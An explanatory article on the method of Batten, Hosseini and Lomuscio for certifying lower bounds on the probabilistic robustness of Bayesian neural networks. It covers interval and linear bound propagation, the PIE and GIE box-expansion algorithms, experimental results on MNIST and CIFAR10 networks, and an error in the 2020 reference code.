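# Verifying the probabilistic robustness of Bayesian neural networks: the method of Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio

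## From fixed weights to random weights: the problem and the 2020 method

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights follow a probability distribution instead of having fixed values. Each draw from the distribution gives an ordinary network. Some of these networks keep the same prediction when an input changes slightly and others do not, so a BNN's robustness is the probability that a randomly drawn network keeps its prediction. Nobody can compute that probability exactly for a network of useful size. Verification methods therefore compute a certified lower bound, a number proved not to exceed the true probability. The bound is more useful when it is closer to the true probability.

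*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, gives two algorithms for computing such bounds. They presented it at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, in Valencia in May 2024. Mehran Hosseini was at King's College London, and Ben Batten and Alessio Lomuscio were at Imperial College London, where Lomuscio leads the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL). Their algorithms improve on a method that Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues at the University of Oxford published in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020).

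### Verifying a network with fixed weights

Suppose an ordinary network f sorts images into classes and classifies an image x correctly. Robustness verification checks whether f gives a safe output for every input in a region X around x. This region is usually a ball of radius ε, which under the most common distance measure means that each pixel may change by at most ε. The safe outputs form a half-space, S = {y : aᵀy ≥ b}, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. To compare the correct class c with a rival class c′, we set b to 0 and give the vector a 1 in position c, −1 in position c′ and zeros elsewhere. An output is then safe if the score of c is at least the score of c′.

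Trying out inputs cannot settle the matter, because the ball contains infinitely many of them and an attack that finds no bad input proves nothing. For a network built from ReLU units, which compute max(t, 0), there is an exact alternative. Such a network is piecewise linear, so a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, can search the entire ball for a counterexample. The weighted sums inside the network are linear already. A ReLU whose input t lies somewhere between l < 0 and u > 0 needs one extra variable δ, equal to 0 or 1, and four constraints on its output y:

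y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ t − l·(1 − δ)

With δ = 1 these force y = t, and with δ = 0 they force y = 0. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used this encoding on networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with ε = 0.1, they found a misclassified perturbation for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest.

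A verifier of this kind is complete, meaning that given enough time it returns either a proof or a counterexample. This can take a long time because the problem is NP-complete. Incomplete verifiers, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains, instead relax the network, enclosing all its possible outputs in a larger, simpler set. If that set is safe, so is the network; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Interval bound propagation, discussed below, requires the least computation of these methods. Verification of fixed networks now has an annual competition. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

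### Putting a distribution on the weights

Training a BNN begins with a prior, a distribution over the weights chosen before any data come in. Batten and colleagues, for instance, give each Bayesian weight a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the networks they trained themselves. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the likelihood, which measures how well a given weight vector w explains the training data D:

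p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

The posterior distribution over the weights has no closed form because the network is non-linear, so practitioners approximate it. In variational inference, they choose a simple family of distributions, typically an independent normal distribution for each weight, and adjust the means and variances to bring the chosen distribution q as close as possible to the posterior. Blundell and colleagues showed how to do this with ordinary backpropagation in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), and both the Oxford and the London researchers trained their networks by variational inference. The trained network has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each weight.

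From here on, "the posterior" means q, the distribution from which the network's weights are sampled. The robustness guarantees hold for q, but they do not measure how closely q resembles the true posterior.

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives a safe output for every input in the region:

P_safe(X, S) = Prob over w ~ q of ( f_w(x′) ∈ S for all x′ ∈ X )

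For P_safe, the weights are drawn once, and the resulting network must be safe at every input in the ball. It would be easier to take each input separately, compute the probability that a random network is safe there, and report the lowest probability. Wicker and colleagues proved that P_safe never exceeds this minimum, and it can be far lower. Suppose half of all draws fail only at one point of the ball and the other half fail only at a different point. Every input is then safe with probability at least one half, but P_safe is zero because no draw is safe on the whole ball.

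Now collect all the weight vectors that pass the test:

C = { w : f_w(x′) ∈ S for all x′ ∈ X }

The safe weight set C contains every weight vector w that makes the network robust. P_safe, the probability of drawing a robust network, therefore equals the posterior mass of C, which is the integral of q(w) over C. This turns a question about inputs and outputs into one about the volume of a region, weighted by q, in a space with one dimension per weight.

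The region C is hard to determine, since deciding whether even a single w belongs to it is the NP-complete verification problem for a fixed network. But a lower bound on P_safe does not require all of C, because the posterior mass of any subset Ĉ of C is at most P_safe. It is therefore enough to find subsets of C that can be verified and whose posterior mass can be computed.

Batten and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network small enough to draw:

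y = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x))

There are two weights, each with an independent standard normal distribution, and no bias terms. The input region is the single point x = 1, and the safe outputs are y ≤ 1. If w₁ is negative, the inner ReLU returns zero, and if w₂ is negative, the outer one does, so in both cases the output is 0, which is safe. The output is unsafe only when both weights are positive and their product is greater than 1. The safe weight set is therefore the whole plane except the area beyond the positive branch of the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. With only two dimensions, we can integrate numerically, which gives P_safe ≈ 0.948. We can compare later results with this value, but no such value is available for realistic networks.

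### Why integer programming does not carry over

MILP is exact for fixed networks, but a linear solver cannot take the weights as extra variables because the constraints would no longer be linear. In a fixed network, each layer computes sums of terms W·z, where W is a known number and z an unknown activation, so each term is linear. If W is also unknown, the term is a product of two variables. The next layer multiplies that product by another unknown weight, so the constraints become polynomials whose degree rises with depth. Even the toy example contains w₂·w₁·x. Batten and colleagues give this as the reason that MILP-based tools "cannot be directly used" for BNNs.

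*Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) avoids the products of weights and activations in one important special case, where the set of weight vectors is a box. In a box, each weight lies in its own interval. Every activation z is at least zero after a ReLU, so if a weight can be anything in [a, b], its product with z can be anything from a·z to b·z. Both limits are linear in z, so the weight drops out as a variable. Inputs to the first layer may be negative, so the researchers split each input into its positive and negative parts. They proved that the resulting constraints have no solution exactly when every network in the box is safe.

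A MILP solver can therefore check one box of weights in a ReLU network, but this does not mean it can find or measure C, and checking takes a lot of computation. Lechner and colleagues tested their approach on three control problems (an unstable linear system, an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance task with three state variables), where they wanted one safe box around the mean so that the controller could reject any weights sampled outside it. Batten and colleagues consider the approach usable only for small networks. Covering a decent share of C may take thousands of boxes, each with its own check, so the work on P_safe has relied on something that takes much less computation.

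### Bounding every network in a box at once

Bound propagation takes less computation. For a network with fixed weights, it starts with intervals containing the inputs and computes, layer by layer, intervals that are sure to contain every activation. Wicker and colleagues extended two versions of it to networks whose weights also lie in intervals.

To multiply a weight interval [a, b] by an activation interval [c, d], interval bound propagation (IBP) computes ac, ad, bc and bd and keeps the smallest and the largest. These are the bounds because w·z is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so its extremes over a rectangle occur at the corners. With w in [−1, 2] and z in [1, 3], the four products are −1, −3, 2 and 6, and the result is [−3, 6]. The lower end of a neuron's input interval is the sum of the lower ends of all the incoming products and the bias interval, and the upper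 end is the sum of the upper ends. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends gives the interval for the neuron's output. If the last layer's interval lies inside S, every network in the box is safe on every input in the region.

For example, in the two-weight network with both weights in [0.1, 0.9], an input of 1 gives a hidden activation in [0.1, 0.9]. Multiplying by w₂ gives corner values 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. The outer ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the output lies in [0.01, 0.81]. This range is below 1, so the box is safe, and a few multiplications have verified the infinitely many networks it contains.

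In this case the interval is exact. In larger networks IBP gives intervals that are too wide, because it treats them as independent of each other. For example, if two hidden neurons both output x, for x in [0, 1], and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. These errors accumulate with depth, so a safe box can fail the check.

Linear bound propagation (LBP) reduces the damage by carrying linear functions through the network in place of plain numbers. Each neuron gets a lower and an upper bound that are still expressed in terms of the inputs and weights, so in the subtraction above the two copies of x cancel. Products of a weight and an activation are again the sticking point, and Wicker and colleagues handle them with McCormick's inequalities, a standard device from non-convex optimisation. With w in [a, b] and z in [c, d],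 both w − a and z − c are at least zero, and so is their product. Multiplying out (w − a)(z − c) ≥ 0 gives

w·z ≥ a·z + c·w − a·c

and doing the same with (b − w)(z − c) ≥ 0 gives

w·z ≤ b·z + c·w − b·c

The curved surface w·z now lies between two planes, which LBP can propagate through the next layer. The resulting bounds are usually tighter than those of IBP but take longer to compute. In an aircraft collision-avoidance test with 512 hidden neurons, Wicker and colleagues needed 136 seconds to process 10,500 sampled boxes with IBP and 723 seconds with LBP. On the toy box, the planes give [0.01, 0.81] again, so the extra computation would not tighten the bounds there.

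### Fixed-box sampling

Bound propagation checks a given box. The 2020 method chooses the boxes with a simple procedure. The method takes the network, the specification and two settings, a number of samples N and a margin λ.

1. Draw a weight vector w from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it in which each weight may move by λ times its own standard deviation in either direction, so the box is [w − λσ, w + λσ].
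3. Propagate the input region and the box through the network together, with IBP or LBP.
4. If the resulting output bounds lie inside S, keep the box. Otherwise throw it away.
5. After N draws, add up the posterior mass of the boxes that remain, counting any overlap only once.

(In the second step the pseudocode of 2020 has the variance where the released code has the standard deviation. Batten and colleagues also use the standard deviation.)

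Sampling from the posterior in the first step puts the boxes where the probability mass is. Badly chosen boxes would give a low bound, but it would still be valid because every box counted has passed the check in step four. By contrast, drawing a few hundred networks and reporting the share that are robust gives an estimate with no guarantee.

The last step is easy for a single box, and this is the payoff for using boxes at all. The weights are independent under q, so the mass of a box is the product, over all the weights, of the chance that each falls in its own interval. For a normal distribution that chance is a difference of two values of the error function, erf. If weight number d has mean μ_d and standard deviation σ_d, and the box allows it to range from ℓ_d to u_d, then

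P(box) = ∏_d ½ · [ erf( (μ_d − ℓ_d) / (σ_d·√2) ) − erf( (μ_d − u_d) / (σ_d·√2) ) ]

For the box with both weights in [0.1, 0.9], each factor is about 0.276 and their product is about 0.076, so verifying this one box shows that P_safe is at least 7.6%.

Adding the masses of several boxes gives the correct total only if the boxes do not overlap. Wicker and colleagues merge overlapping boxes before summing. A fuller version of the work, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023), uses a Bonferroni bound for the general case, which corrects the sum for overlaps without overstating the total. Batten and colleagues describe an exact calculation by inclusion and exclusion, which subtracts the mass shared by each pair of boxes, adds back the mass shared by each set of three, and so on. The code released with the 2020 paper handles overlaps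 incorrectly.

The method is sound but not complete. A discarded box may contain unsafe weights, or it may be safe but have bounds too loose to prove it, and the algorithm cannot tell these cases apart. According to the 2023 paper, the bound need not converge to P_safe however many samples one draws, because bound propagation always leaves some slack.

The margin λ is hard to choose because the same value applies to every sample, and, as Wicker and colleagues point out, a wider box holds more mass if it passes but is more likely to fail. Suppose that, for the toy network, the method draws the weight vectors (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, −1), with λ = 0.4. The first gives the box already verified, which has mass 0.076. The second gives a box in which both weights lie in [−1.4, −0.6], where the output is always 0, and its mass is 0.037. The certified bound is about 0.114, far below the true value of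 0.948. If λ is raised to 0.6, the first box includes weights of 1.1, whose product of 1.21 is unsafe, so the method discards it. The second box's mass grows to 0.084, which is now the entire bound, although a much larger box around (−1, −1) would also have been safe. The first sample would have suited λ = 0.5, but no single value suits both, which is why Batten and colleagues enlarge each box separately until it can no longer be verified.

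## How the two algorithms enlarge safe regions of weights

A poor choice of λ loses some mass in the two-weight network, but it can lose almost all of it in a network of realistic size. This is because the mass of a box is a product with one factor per weight, and the product of enough factors can be close to 0 even when each factor is very close to 1. Batten and colleagues give the example of a network with 1,000 weights and a box that extends 3 standard deviations either side of the mean. A single normally distributed weight falls inside its interval about 99.7% of the time, but all 1,000 do so together less than 8% of the time.

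One of the MNIST networks in their tests, with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, has 101,770 weights, counting biases. A box of 3 standard deviations around the mean of that network holds less than 10⁻¹¹⁹ of the posterior mass. Wider boxes hold the following shares:

| Half-width, in standard deviations | Mass of a box centred on the mean | Average mass of a box centred on a sampled weight vector |
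|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | below 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| 4.5 | 50% | below 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| 5 | 94% | about 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 11% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 93% |

The last column matters more in practice because both fixed-box sampling and the newer algorithms centre their boxes on samples. The difference between two independent draws from a normal distribution has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single draw, so a box around a sample must be √2 times as wide as a box around the mean to hold the same probability mass on average.

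Drawing more samples does not make up for boxes that are too small. N boxes of one size can hold at most N times the mass of a box of that size centred on the mean, so it would take almost 600 non-overlapping boxes of 4 standard deviations to match one centred box of 5 standard deviations. Batten and colleagues note that the number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of weights. It is better to make each box as large as the verifier can verify, and this size differs from image to image.

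Boxes this wide can pass because the standard deviations are often tiny. They are around 0.00001 in the six MNIST networks that Batten and colleagues reused from Wicker and colleagues, so moving a weight by 7 standard deviations changes it by only about 0.00007.

### Pure Iterative Expansion

The simpler of the two algorithms, Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE), starts with the same box as fixed-box sampling and keeps enlarging it as long as the check succeeds. It takes as input the number of samples, N, and a step size, λ.

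1. Draw a weight vector w from the posterior and set j to 1.
2. Build the box [w − jλσ, w + jλσ] and propagate it through the network together with the input region.
3. If the output bounds lie inside S, record this box in place of the previous one, raise j by 1 and repeat step 2.
4. At the first failure, add the last recorded box to the collection, if there is one, and return to step 1.
5. After N draws, compute the posterior mass of the collection as in fixed-box sampling.

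The choice of λ matters less in PIE, where it is only the step by which a box grows, than in fixed-box sampling, where it is the final half-width of every box. If r is the largest half-width that passes for a given sample, PIE stops at the largest multiple of λ that does not exceed r. This takes roughly r/λ checks and gives a half-width within λ of r.

For the sample (0.5, 0.5) in the two-weight network, r is 0.5, because the upper corner of the box is then (1, 1) and the output just reaches the limit of 1. With a step of 0.1, the search finds this box after six checks, the last of which fails. With a step of 0.3, it stops at 0.3 because 0.6 is too wide. With any step above 0.5, it certifies nothing from this sample.

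With small steps, large networks need many iterations to produce a useful bound, because the first few boxes hold practically no mass. On the MNIST networks, Batten and colleagues found that PIE needed 8 iterations before the bound became meaningful and at most 13 to reach its highest value. This late, sudden rise fits the pattern in the table above. A larger λ would reduce the number of iterations, even to one, but they advise against it because someone would again have to search for a good λ by hand, and the coarser steps could lower the final bound.

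With interval bound propagation (IBP), stopping at the first failure doesn't miss any box that would pass, because enlarging a box never narrows its output intervals, so every later box would fail too. PIE can also use linear bound propagation (LBP) or any other sound verifier for boxes of weights, and a tighter one would let the boxes grow further. Tightness matters because bound propagation becomes looser as networks grow, just when the algorithm depends most on verifying single large boxes. Batten and colleagues name this as a main obstacle to scaling.

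### Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion

PIE enlarges a box at the same rate in every direction, so it stops growing the box in all directions once it can't safely grow in one. Around (0.5, 0.5), raising both weights eventually makes the output unsafe, while lowering them does not. PIE still stops lowering them when it can no longer raise them.

Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE) uses the gradient to tell such directions apart. We can call aᵀf_w(x) the safety score. For a classifier, it is the correct class's output minus its rival's. After drawing w, GIE uses one pass of backpropagation to compute the derivative gᵢ of the safety score with respect to each weight, at w and the original input x.

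If gᵢ is positive, raising weight i makes the output safer, so the box should extend further upwards in that dimension. If gᵢ is negative, it should extend further downwards. A derivative of zero means that small changes to the weight have no effect, and GIE extends the box further both ways. The extra stretch, ρ, is a second setting, and the upward and downward steps are

vᵢ⁺ = λσᵢ(1 + ρ) if gᵢ ≥ 0, and λσᵢ if gᵢ < 0

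vᵢ⁻ = λσᵢ(1 + ρ) if gᵢ ≤ 0, and λσᵢ if gᵢ > 0

The box in round j is [w − j·v⁻, w + j·v⁺]. Everything else works as in PIE, and setting ρ to 0 gives PIE exactly.

Zero derivatives are common in ReLU networks. A neuron whose input is negative outputs 0, and still does after a slight change to its incoming weights. In the first layer, the derivative for a weight is also proportional to the pixel it multiplies. Most of an MNIST image is black, and black pixels usually have the value 0, which gives every weight that multiplies one a zero derivative. Changing these weights can still affect the network's output elsewhere in the input region, which includes images whose black pixels are slightly lighter.

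Stretching even one side of each interval can add a lot of mass in high dimensions. For example, the box of 4 standard deviations around the mean of the 101,770-weight network holds 0.16% of the mass. With ρ set to 0.5, each interval reaches 6 standard deviations on one side, so nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the other side. This roughly halves the loss per weight, so the mass of the whole box rises to about 4%, the square root of its earlier value. If half of the weights had zero derivatives, their intervals would stretch both ways, and the mass would be about 20%. The larger box must still pass the check.

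GIE computes the gradient once per sample, and that gradient describes the network only near one weight vector and one input. As the box grows, inactive neurons can become active, and a direction that looked safe can turn out to be unsafe. GIE also uses only the sign of each derivative, so it stretches the box as far for a weight that barely improves the safety score as for one that improves it greatly. A misleading gradient, like a badly placed sample, can lower the bound, but the bound remains valid.

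The gradient also takes little computation compared with bound propagation. Batten and colleagues measured a 3.3% increase in running time for the network with 128 hidden neurons and a 0.2% increase for their largest MNIST network, which has two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each.

### The algorithms on the two-weight network

For the sample (0.5, 0.5), let λ be 0.2 and ρ be 0.5. Safe outputs here are those no greater than 1, so the safety score is −y. With x = 1 and both weights positive, y is w₁w₂. The derivatives of −y are therefore −w₂ and −w₁, both equal to −0.5 at the sample. Lowering either weight makes the output safer, and GIE takes downward steps of 0.3 and upward steps of 0.2. Both weights have the same interval throughout:

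| Method | Round | Interval for each weight | Largest output | Result | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | only | [0.3, 0.7] | 0.49 | passes | 2.0% |
| PIE | 1 | [0.3, 0.7] | 0.49 | passes | 2.0% |
| PIE | 2 | [0.1, 0.9] | 0.81 | passes | 7.6% |
| PIE | 3 | [−0.1, 1.1] | 1.21 | fails | – |
| GIE | 1 | [0.2, 0.7] | 0.49 | passes | 3.2% |
| GIE | 2 | [−0.1, 0.9] | 0.81 | passes | 12.7% |
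| GIE | 3 | [−0.4, 1.1] | 1.21 | fails | – |

From one sample, fixed-box sampling certifies 2.0% of the posterior probability, PIE 7.6% and GIE 12.7%, while the true P_safe is about 94.8%. PIE and GIE stop after the same number of rounds because the upper corner of the box limits both, but GIE covers more of the safe region at lower weights. A larger ρ would increase GIE's coverage further, since lowering the weights is always safe in this example. With ρ = 5, the second box is [−1.9, 0.9] in each weight and contains 62% of the posterior probability.

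PIE sometimes finds a larger safe region than GIE. From the sample (−1, −1), where the output and both derivatives are zero, GIE moves all the sides by 0.3 per round. After six rounds it reaches [−2.8, 0.8], with 61.7% of the mass, and the seventh round fails with the upper corner at 1.1. PIE moves the sides by 0.2 per round. It reaches the same box after nine rounds and completes a tenth, which gives [−3, 1] and 70.6% of the mass. The fixed box around this sample holds 0.9%.

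That 70.6% is close to the 70.8% that the best possible single box can certify for this network. That box includes all weight vectors in which neither weight exceeds 1. Getting nearer to 0.948 would take several boxes, so more samples still help in two dimensions. Batten and colleagues plot the area each method covers for the same network, with four samples, λ = 1 and two rounds of expansion. GIE covers the most, followed by PIE and then fixed-box sampling.

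### What Proposition 3.1 proves

Batten and colleagues also state a general result, Proposition 3.1 in the February 2024 version of their paper. When the three methods use the same sampled weight vectors, the bounds from PIE and GIE are each at least as high as the bound from fixed-box sampling, and none of the three exceeds P_safe.

The last part holds because every box in every collection has passed a sound check. PIE's first box is [w − λσ, w + λσ], the same box that fixed-box sampling uses. If it passes, PIE ends with this box or a larger one that contains it. If it fails, neither method adds a box for that sample. PIE's collection therefore covers everything that the fixed boxes cover, and its mass is at least as great.

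The same argument does not work for GIE, for which the paper says only that the proof is similar, because GIE never tests the fixed box. Its first box is already stretched, and if that box fails, GIE moves on to the next sample without adding a box, even if the smaller fixed box would have passed.

The two-weight network gives a counterexample that is not in the paper, using the single sample (−0.5, 1.5) with λ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5.

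- The fixed box lets w₁ range over [−1.3, 0.3] and w₂ over [0.7, 2.3]. The largest output is 0.3 × 2.3 = 0.69, so the box passes and certifies 12.1%.
- At the sample, w₁ is negative, so the inner ReLU is inactive and both derivatives are zero. GIE stretches each side to 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.
- GIE's first box lets w₁ range over [−1.7, 0.7] and w₂ over [0.3, 2.7]. The largest output is 0.7 × 2.7 = 1.89, which is unsafe, so GIE certifies nothing.

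The stretched box fails because it contains unsafe networks, not because the bounds are loose. This can happen for any positive ρ, however small. From this sample, a box with equal half-widths is safe up to a half-width of about 0.914. Choosing λ slightly below that value can make the fixed box pass and the stretched one fail. With ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, the largest output is 0.96 in the fixed box and 1.22 in the stretched one.

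Batten and colleagues warn that GIE need not give a higher bound than PIE, because a large ρ may extend the box into unsafe weights. If this happens in the first round, GIE can also give a lower bound than fixed-box sampling. The abstract in the conference proceedings still states that they prove both algorithms compute tighter bounds than the earlier method.

A simple repair would be for GIE to test the fixed box first, record it if it passes, and only then try the stretched boxes. Each stretched box contains the fixed one, so the argument for PIE would apply, though GIE would need one more check per sample. The flaw probably matters little in practice, because Batten and colleagues recommend starting with a small box, and in a large network a small box that GIE misses would have held almost no mass.

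Even for PIE, the proposition is weaker than "provably tighter" suggests. It allows the two bounds to be equal, as in the counterexample, where PIE's second box fails and its result is the fixed box. It also assumes that both methods use the same λ, although the best λ for fixed-box sampling is usually much larger than a sensible step for PIE. From (0.5, 0.5), a fixed box with λ = 0.5 certifies 11.7%, more than the 7.6% PIE reaches in steps of 0.2. PIE would also reach 11.7% if its step divided 0.5 exactly, because it would then try the same box along the way.

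The comparison also doesn't account for computation. Fixed-box sampling makes one verifier call per sample, so it could have tried three samples with the three calls that PIE and GIE each made for the single sample (0.5, 0.5). Three boxes with λ = 0.2 can hold at most 7.5% of the mass in total, almost as much as PIE's 7.6%. Much of PIE's advantage at a given λ in two dimensions could therefore come from the extra calls. With 101,770 weights, a few more small boxes would add practically nothing, but a few more rounds of expansion can take a box from a negligible share of the mass to most of it. The proposition covers neither case, so Batten and colleagues allowed each method the same total number of verifier calls per image in their experiments.

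## What the experiments found, and the error in the earlier code

With the same limit on verifier calls, fixed-box sampling can try up to 14 samples on the MNIST networks for each one that PIE expands, since PIE may use 13 successful calls and one failed call on a single sample. Batten and colleagues also tuned the box size for fixed-box sampling by grid search. GIE's gradient calculation doesn't count towards the limit, but it takes little time.

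### Results on nine networks

Eight of the test networks classify MNIST digits. Six come from the 2020 work by Wicker and colleagues, and Batten and colleagues trained the other two (2x50 and 2x150 in the table, where 2x50 means two hidden layers of 50 neurons each). The ninth network sorts small colour photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset into ten classes. Its five convolutional layers have fixed weights, and only the three layers after them, with 256, 64 and 10 neurons, are Bayesian.

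The last three columns give the certified lower bound on P_safe, averaged over the test images. The fixed-box figures come from a corrected version of the 2020 code.

| Network | Input perturbation ε | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Fixed-box sampling | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x128 | 0.025 | 96% | 40% | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| 1x256 | 0.025 | 94% | 42% | 22.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
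| 1x512 | 0.025 | 94% | 36% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 2x256 | 0.001 | 92% | 16% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 2x512 | 0.001 | 82% | 2% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2x1024 | 0.001 | 68% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2x50 | 0.01 | 96% | 70% | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| 2x150 | 0.001 | 92% | 54% | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 0 | 72% | 2% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

The attack is projected gradient descent, a standard search for harmful perturbations, which allows perturbations of up to 0.05 for every network. The certificates all cover smaller perturbations, so the attack column and the certified bounds aren't directly comparable.

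Batten and colleagues claim in the abstract that their bounds are "up to 40% tighter", but this figure does not match the table in absolute or relative terms. The largest absolute gain is 32.4 percentage points, on 1x128, while the bound for 1x512 rises to 3.7 times its earlier value. They also write that their bounds are often more than double the earlier ones, which is true of three of the nine networks, all with a single hidden layer. In the conclusion they report a marked improvement on all benchmarks, but none of the methods certified anything for 2x1024, and the bound for 2x256 rose by only two percentage points.

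Most of the improvement over fixed-box sampling comes from expanding the boxes. Averaged over the nine networks, the bound is 31.4% for fixed-box sampling, 43.0% for PIE and 45.6% for GIE. The gradient, which only GIE uses, adds at most 4.5 points on any MNIST network and 8.5 points on the CIFAR10 network. On 2x512 it accounts for the whole gain, because PIE did no better than fixed-box sampling.

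Small differences in the table may mean little. Every accuracy is an even number, which is consistent with a test set of 50 images, the size that Batten and colleagues give for one of their follow-up experiments. If the test set was that size, a single image would change the accuracy by two percentage points, which is the entire gain on the 2x256 network.

Seven of the nine fixed-box results are also even whole numbers, as if each image had scored either 0% or 100%. This is plausible because a box that holds a useful share of the posterior usually holds nearly all of it. The average bound is then roughly the share of images for which the box passes. PIE can raise that average on images for which only a slightly smaller box passes.

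### How much the certificates cover

The input perturbations are small. If pixels run from 0 to 1, one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, so a perturbation of 0.025 is about six grey levels and 0.001 is about a quarter of one. Four of the MNIST networks have certificates for 0.001, which is too small to turn one 8-bit image into another.

The CIFAR10 certificate uses ε = 0, so the input region is a single image and P_safe is the probability that a randomly drawn network classifies that image correctly. The bound of 35.6% therefore accounts only for uncertainty in the weights. It shows that GIE can handle a network with convolutional layers, but it is not evidence of robustness to altered images.

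The posterior standard deviations of the weights are about 0.001 in the two newer MNIST networks, roughly 100 times those in the six older ones. The newer networks are more accurate under attack, at 70% and 54% compared with 42% or less for the older ones. Batten and colleagues attribute this to the wider posterior, but the networks also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the posterior's effect.

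When the posterior is very narrow, all the networks drawn from it are nearly the same, so P_safe should be close to 0 or 1 for most images. The certified bounds follow this pattern. For 1x256, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1% when the gradient was not used. GIE can improve little on these images, because either the bound is already almost perfect or the expansion reaches unsafe weights before the box contains much probability mass.

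### Testing the gradient

To measure the gradient's contribution, Batten and colleagues varied ρ, the extra stretch in directions that appear safe based on the gradient. The best value was above zero for every network they plotted, but both that value and the size of the benefit varied between networks. So although GIE's starting box needs little tuning, someone must still choose ρ.

The CIFAR10 network was the most sensitive to ρ. Only 68.6% of its correctly classified images had bounds at the extremes, so more of the bounds could improve. On one image, the bound rose from 36.5% with ρ = 0 to 97.8% with ρ = 0.2. The researchers picked this image as an illustration. On average, the gradient raised the bound on this network much less, from 27.1% to 35.6%.

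### The remaining gap and the limits on size

For most of the networks, even the new bounds are lower than an estimate from sampling. Batten and colleagues made this estimate by drawing 50 networks from the posterior and checking each one with interval bound propagation (IBP). The estimate is itself likely to be lower than P_safe, apart from sampling error, because IBP can fail to verify a robust network.

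The estimate is more useful as a rough upper limit on what boxes can certify. If IBP verifies a whole box, it would also verify each network in that box individually, so no collection of IBP-verified boxes can hold more probability mass than the networks that pass individually. The limit may be somewhat higher with linear bound propagation, which is usually tighter. The remaining gap therefore probably comes more from the boxes than from the verifier's performance on single networks. A small number of boxes may not match the shape of the safe weight set, and the output bounds loosen as a box widens.

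The bounds also fall as networks grow. Among the older networks with two hidden layers, GIE's bound drops from 74.0% at about 270,000 weights to 26.1% at 670,000 and zero at 1.9 million. These networks become less accurate as they grow, so part of the drop may be a real loss of robustness. The networks with one hidden layer are clearer evidence that the bound itself loosens with size, because their accuracy, with and without an attack, changes little between 102,000 and 407,000 weights, while GIE's bound falls from 58.4% to 37.3%.

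Batten and colleagues describe methods of this kind as "extremely sensitive to parameter count". They expect a tighter verifier to help but did not test one.

### The error in the 2020 code

While running these comparisons, Batten and colleagues found that the code released with the 2020 paper computes the total mass of the verified boxes incorrectly. Let p_{i,d} be the probability that weight d falls in its interval in box i. If the boxes do not overlap, their total mass is

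Σ_i ∏_d p_{i,d}

The correct calculation multiplies across the weights of each box and then adds up the boxes. The code works in the opposite order. For each weight, it pools the intervals from all the verified boxes, merges any that overlap, and computes the probability that the weight falls in any of them. It then multiplies these probabilities across the weights. When the intervals for each weight are separate, the result is

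∏_d Σ_i p_{i,d}

If two boxes in two dimensions have separate intervals that each have probability 0.3, each box has mass 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and together they have mass 0.18. The code adds 0.3 and 0.3 for each weight and multiplies the sums, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The extra 0.18 comes from two regions that the verifier never checked, which combine the first weight's interval from one box with the second weight's interval from the other.

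They may contain unsafe networks, as the two-weight network from the earlier sections shows. Suppose fixed-box sampling with λ = 2 draws the weight vectors (−1.5, 0) and (0, −1.5).

- In the first box, w₁ lies in [−3.5, 0.5] and w₂ in [−2, 2]. The largest output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the box passes.
- The second box has the same two intervals the other way round, and it also passes.
- Each box has mass 0.660, and their overlap has mass 0.447. Together they hold 0.660 + 0.660 − 0.447, or about 0.872.
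- The code would merge the intervals for each weight into [−3.5, 2] and report about 0.955.

The true P_safe is about 0.948, so the code's result is not a lower bound. The merged region includes the network with w₁ = w₂ = 2, whose output of 4 is unsafe.

The overstatement can be much greater in a large network. Suppose that ten boxes with a half-width of 4 standard deviations pass verification for the 1x128 network. Together, they contain on average less than 10⁻¹⁹⁹ of the posterior mass. But the ten samples have different values for each weight, so the merged intervals are wider than the original ones, and the code would report a mass of about 92%.

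Batten and colleagues asked two machine-learning experts to check this part of the code without telling them that it might contain an error. Both independently found the same mistake.

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio consider the 2020 method correct and only its implementation faulty. The 2020 pseudocode does add up the masses of whole boxes, but it first merges any that overlap, and the description of that step is ambiguous. Wicker and colleagues write that they merge the boxes "iteratively over each dimension". If this means joining the intervals weight by weight, as the code does, the merged boxes would already contain unverified weights before their masses were added.

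### Counting overlapping boxes

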